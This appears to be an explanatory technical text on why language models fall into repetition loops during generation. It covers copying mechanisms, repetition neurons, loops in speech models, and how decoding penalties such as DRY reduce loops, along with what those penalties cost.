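Repetition reverses a model's preference when its effect is larger than the advantage of the more credible source or the known answer. In experiments on source credibility, one extra identical copy of a table reversed the preference when the entity was fictional and the model had to choose between two versions without step-by-step reasoning. In experiments on stored knowledge, one false statement was often enough to override the known answer in base models of up to 8 billion parameters, provided that the prompt then repeated the statement's wording. The false statement's advantage was much smaller when a question followed instead.

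No experiment here tests a repeated claim against both a credible source and a known fact. It is uncertain whether the preference for government tables would fall further with ten copies, since earlier experiments found that the effect of adding copies can level off or reverse, and that some answers may never change. It is also uncertain whether the commercial models that followed reliable sources would resist repetition, because each false claim in those tests appeared only once. Larger base models were less affected by a single planted falsehood, but those tests didn't include repeated claims with named sources.

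## How generated text falls into repetition

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose how many copies a prompt contained. When a model generates its own text, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next one. If it repeats a phrase, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, and the next copy raises that likelihood further.

### From one copy to a loop

Suppose a model describing a hotel has written "The hotel has a pool. The hotel has a". Copying heads now raise the probability of "pool" to, say, 40%, compared with 30% for "bar".

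Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model writes "pool" even though its probability is only 40%. The full stop and another "The hotel has a" are then very likely to follow, because each of these tokens continues a longer match with the earlier text. When the model completes the sentence again, its context contains two copies instead of one, and the probability of "pool" rises to 60%. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the repetition continues indefinitely unless another token becomes the most probable.

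With sampling, the program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "bar" can still break the loop. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to reach a set total, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. The table assumes that every token except "pool" is certain.

| Copies so far | Probability of "pool" | Chance that plain sampling is still looping after this step | Top-p 0.9 |
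|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Other words possible |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.24 | Other words possible |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | Other words possible |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.18 | Only "pool" |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.17 | Only "pool" |

With plain sampling, the repetition usually stops early, but a run that contains four copies has an 89% chance of producing two more. With top-p, such a run can't end, because the probability of "pool" alone exceeds 0.9, which makes it the only candidate.

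Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call this a lock. They point out that while a loop continues, its text is known in advance, so the chance of m more copies after the first k is a simple product:

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j$$

Here $Q_j$ is the probability that the model writes another complete copy when the context holds $j$ copies. Researchers can therefore calculate how long a loop would last by feeding a model repeated text, without waiting for one to occur.

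Chen and Wang did this with eleven models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, repeating sentences and short passages up to 200 times. With top-p 0.9, 71% to 100% of the texts were locked throughout the last ten copies, depending on the model. With plain sampling, no text locked, but after 200 copies the median chance of leaving the loop during one copy was about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1 in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B.

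A loop can therefore last a long time without a lock, and free generation confirms this. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output, such as tables, lists and dialogue, and counted how many of 360 outputs were still looping at the 3,000-token limit. They also varied the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 0.6 turns an 80/20 split between two tokens into 91/9.

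| Sampling method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings (temperature 0.6, with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, all tokens allowed | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, all tokens allowed | 24 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature accounts for more of these loops than discarding the less likely tokens does. Loops were also more common in structured output than in prose. With the recommended settings, they appeared in 21% of Qwen's structured outputs and none of its prose, and in 16% of Llama's structured outputs and 7% of its prose.

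Wang found that extra copies can make a word less likely in a new sentence, but this does little to prevent loops, because a looping model is always in the middle of the next copy.

### Loops that arise and loops that are induced

Copying is a better explanation for why a loop continues than for why it starts, since the first repetition has only one earlier occurrence to follow. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared loops that began after ordinary text with loops they induced by example.

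In one experiment, Pythia-1.4B was given the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and continued them greedily for up to 300 tokens. It fell into repetition 82.5% of the time. The natural condition used the prompts that led to loops. The induced condition used only the repeated sequence from each loop, presented twice, and the model always continued repeating it. Because the output was the same in both conditions, any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop started.

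The researchers measured the entropy of each prediction, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. They also trained a map from each attention head's output to the vocabulary and used it to score how much the head favoured the token that continued the loop over the most likely alternative. The score is positive when the head favoured the token that continued the loop.

| Pythia-1.4B | Natural loop | Induced loop |
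|---|---|---|
| Probability of the repeated tokens | High from the start | Low at first, then rises steeply |
| Entropy | Low from the start | High at first, falls after the second cycle |
| Two shared heads, L4H4 and L9H9 | Jump to their peak at the second cycle | Become active sooner |
| L8H12 | About 0.15 | Negative |
| L10H2 | Never above 0.05 | About 0.15 |
| The other heads | Many favour the loop a little | Most near 0, a few as low as −0.18 |

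Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the shared heads need two copies of the repeated text. An induced prompt already contains both, but in a natural loop the model has to generate them first. On this account, the surrounding text leads the model into the repetition, and copying then takes over. By the later cycles, the model was highly confident in both induced and natural repetition.

The way natural prompts were selected helps explain the difference in initial confidence. The study included a natural prompt only if the model's most probable tokens led into the loop, so the repeated sequence was bound to be fairly probable after that prompt. In the induced condition, the same sequence often began mid-sentence, with no earlier text to make it likely. A supporter of the summing view could argue that the same copying mechanism operated in both conditions and that the natural context added its own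 support.

The heads are harder to explain that way. L4H4 faded after the second cycle in natural loops but stayed active in induced ones, although the model was repeating the same words. This suggests that the earlier text changed what the head contributed, as the interactive view predicts. But the most likely rival token can differ between the two conditions, which would change a head's score even if its output stayed the same. Mahaut and Franzon also didn't switch off any heads, so it isn't known which of them sustain the loop.

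Under random sampling, when the prompt already contained several cycles, the induced loops mostly kept the same words even if top-p discarded very little, while the natural loops changed their wording more. In one example, the model kept producing the title of a film download at every setting when given the induced prompt, but with the natural prompt it moved on to other text once the threshold reached 0.6.

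The two kinds of loop were more alike in the smallest model, Pythia-70m, which relied on the same two heads for both. The results for Pythia-6.9B resembled those for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but they are less reliable because the researchers ran Pythia-6.9B at reduced numerical precision.

### Neurons that respond to repetition

MLP layers also contribute to looping. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, searched for neurons that become more active when a model starts to repeat itself. They generated 1,000 looping texts with each of four models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters and located the point where the repeated sequence appeared for the second time. For each neuron n, they calculated

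$$\Delta_n = \bar a_n^{\text{after}} - \bar a_n^{\text{before}}$$

where the two terms are its average activation over the 30 tokens after that point and the 30 tokens before it. Only a small number of neurons had large values. In Gemma-2B, the activation of the top four kept rising as the repetition went on.

In every model, the last layer had the most repetition neurons, and the middle layers had a smaller cluster. In Gemma-2B, both clusters were near layers with many induction heads, although induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B did not show this pattern. Some of their earlier repetition neurons were in the same layers as heads that attend to a previous copy of the current token, rather than to the token after that copy, as induction heads do.

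Setting the neurons to zero from the start of the repetition reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, so most still looped. Activating the neurons in ordinary text produced more loops than activating random neurons, though random ones also caused many. In one text about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence normally and then began repeating text from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying from the context and don't just make the latest word more likely.

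*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* tested whether removing repetition neurons also damages learning from examples. Llama-3.1-8B received ten labelled examples and had to classify a new item, for instance by whether a string like "X H X H" followed a repeating pattern. The table gives the range of changes across five such tasks, in percentage points. Half the items followed the pattern and half didn't, so the change in a task's overall accuracy is the average of its two changes.

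| Switched off | Pattern items correct | Other items correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 middle-layer neurons | −1.5 to −7.0 | +0.4 to +6.6 | −1.4 to +0.4 |
| 250 late-layer neurons | −38.0 to −68.0 | +4.7 to +42.6 | −10.8 to −19.0 |
| Top 3% of induction heads | −53.1 to −77.1 | +3.2 to +37.9 | −18.8 to −31.1 |

The study emphasises the collapse on pattern items, but that collapse is partly a shift towards giving the other answer. Overall accuracy falls much less, though the loss is still serious for the late neurons and the induction heads.

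Removing the late neurons cut looping by up to 40%. Removing the middle neurons also reduced looping, with almost no loss in classification performance. In translation, removing the middle neurons lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, by at most 0.8 points, while removing the late neurons lowered it by 3.6 to 12.0 points. The middle neurons are therefore the better target for reducing looping without losing other abilities.

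Switching off induction heads was a poor way to reduce repetition. Switching off the top 3% reduced looping sharply, but switching off random heads also helped somewhat, and repetition returned when more induction heads were switched off. Their effect on a loop evidently depends on which other parts of the model are still working, which fits the earlier report that GPT-2 small became more repetitive without its top induction heads.

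### "Purple" in a spoken conversation

Speech models are also useful for studying this feedback because they generate output continuously. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) tested Moshi and PersonaPlex, two models that listen and speak at the same time. They inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model used it in the next 20 seconds. Both models used the word more often when it had been inserted more times, and the effect was stronger in PersonaPlex.

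The same pattern preceded spontaneous loops in PersonaPlex, where the word that would dominate a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began. Typical examples were "you", "then" and "yeah". Over replayed conversations of up to an hour, the text output became repetitive in 65% of Moshi's 40 runs and 90% of PersonaPlex's.

Besides feedback, losing the start of the context can cause repetition. Both models keep about four minutes of context and discard the oldest entries. In Moshi, permanently keeping only the first entry raised the share of runs without repetition from 35% to 90%. Kim and colleagues suspect that losing this entry creates a mismatch with training, where it was always present. The first entry is also a common attention sink, so losing it might shift attention to recent words, but they didn't test this.

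Penalising recently used words stopped repetition in Moshi's text entirely, even without keeping the first entry. In speech, however, lowering the scores of words makes silence relatively more likely, so the researchers had to raise the scores of all words together to compensate. The text also showed less repetition than the audio, whose transcripts contained repetition in all 40 untreated runs of each model and still in 2 to 8 of 40 after both fixes.

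### Penalising words or sequences

Most text generators offer similar penalties, which change the logits just before the program picks a token. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each appearance. Both penalize the reuse of a token regardless of context.

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", instead assumes that a loop is an exact sequence. It penalises a token only if that token would extend a passage that has occurred before. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, define the penalty as

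$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\, b^{\,n-a} \qquad \text{if } n \ge a$$

where n is the number of tokens just before the current position that match the earlier passage. With the usual settings, λ is 0.8, b is 1.75 and a is 2.

Take the text "She opened the door and smiled. He opened the door and". The last four words match an earlier passage that continued with "smiled". With presence and frequency penalties of 0.5, and one token per word, three possible next words lose the following amounts from their logits:

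| Next word | Earlier uses | Presence | Frequency | DRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "smiled" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.45 |
| "the" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "left" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The frequency penalty lowers the score of "the" the most, which is harmless here. DRY divides the odds of "smiled" against "left" by about 12 and does not penalize "the". After a match of ten tokens, DRY would subtract about 70 from the repeated token's logit, which in practice prevents the repetition.

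Another common method, the multiplicative repetition penalty, lowers the logit of any token that has already appeared. It divides the logit by a constant if the logit is positive and multiplies it by the constant if the logit is negative. The penalty's strength is partly arbitrary because logits have no fixed zero. With a constant of 1.25, a logit of 10 falls by 2. Subtracting 5 from every logit before applying the penalty would leave the model's original probabilities unchanged, but the same token's logit would then fall by only 1.

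Whether a penalty can end an established loop depends on whether the penalty keeps growing. In Chen and Wang's repeated texts, the median log-odds of continuing the loop reached between 6 and 18 after 200 copies, so subtracting 1 changes little. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of the texts locked under top-p 0.9. A frequency penalty that counted tokens over the whole text left none locked by the end, but one that counted only the last 64 tokens left most of them locked.

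### What the penalties cost

Weidmann, who invented DRY, and colleagues compared the methods on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often a new token extended an earlier sequence of at least four tokens. They also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on school-level mathematics problems using some of the same methods.

| Control | Tokens extending an earlier sequence | Mathematics, Llama-3-70B |
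|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 92.1% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | Not tested |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | Not tested |
| Multiplicative penalty | 8.3% | 88.4% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 92.0% |
| Ban on repeated sequences of four tokens | 4.3% | 81.2% |

In blind comparisons of text from Qwen2.5-7B, people saw no clear difference in fluency or formatting between DRY and no repetition control. They preferred DRY's formatting to the multiplicative penalty's in 64% of comparisons and preferred the multiplicative penalty's in 8%, often because the multiplicative penalty had broken lists or speaker names. An automatic measure of similarity to human writing fell from 0.077 to 0.062 with the frequency penalty and rose to 0.095 with DRY. These scores are weak evidence about fluency because the human texts came from Wikipedia, while the prompts included stories and dialogue.

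To protect formatting, DRY never penalises "breakers", which are tokens such as line breaks, colons and quotation marks, and its matches can't extend across them. When Weidmann and colleagues removed the breakers, DRY wrongly penalised a necessary formatting token at 28.4% of steps, up from 1.2%.

Chen and Wang found that the same protection leaves a gap. If a loop consists of short lines or data fields, every match stops at the nearest breaker, so the penalty can't grow. They inserted colons at regular intervals into repeated text. With six tokens between colons, 61% of the texts that had locked under top-p stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% with eight tokens. Their remedy is to count how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, ignoring breakers, and to increase the penalty exponentially with that count. These are the totals for 1,800 structured outputs from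 five models:

| Sampler | Outputs with a loop | Still looping at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count | 34 | 0 |
| With the count alone | 92 | 1 |

Chen and Wang also disagree with Weidmann and colleagues about how much DRY harms reasoning. In Chen and Wang's tests on smaller models, DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, probably because derivations reuse the same expressions. Using the count alone restored the usual accuracy. The two studies used different models, and Chen and Wang's version of DRY had more chances to find a match because it looked back over 4,096 tokens, compared with 1,024 in Weidmann and colleagues' main experiments. The result for Llama-3-70B therefore doesn't show that DRY is safe for mathematics in general.

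No penalty can distinguish an unwanted loop from repetition that the user requested. When Chen and Wang asked two models to repeat a text word for word, DRY reduced the success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The frequency penalty also harmed responses to ordinary requests. With counts taken over a long stretch of text, it prevented most endless loops in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced the share of requested list items that the model supplied from 66% to 43%.

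### Looping in larger models

Larger open models still loop, though less often. In Chen and Wang's tests with the recommended settings, 4.5% of 200 outputs from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B contained a loop, compared with 15.6% of 500 from Qwen3-4B on the same prompts. DRY reduced the number of looping outputs from the larger model from nine to four.

Weidmann and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B, both compressed to four-bit precision, which can increase repetition. Without a penalty, 8.8% of Llama's tokens and 7.6% of GPT-OSS's extended an earlier sequence, and DRY roughly halved both figures. The researchers call these figures loop rates, but they also include legitimate repetition, such as a recurring name or a requested quotation, so the share of outputs stuck in a loop must have been lower. Neither study tested the leading commercial systems, so these figures don't show how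 often those systems loop.
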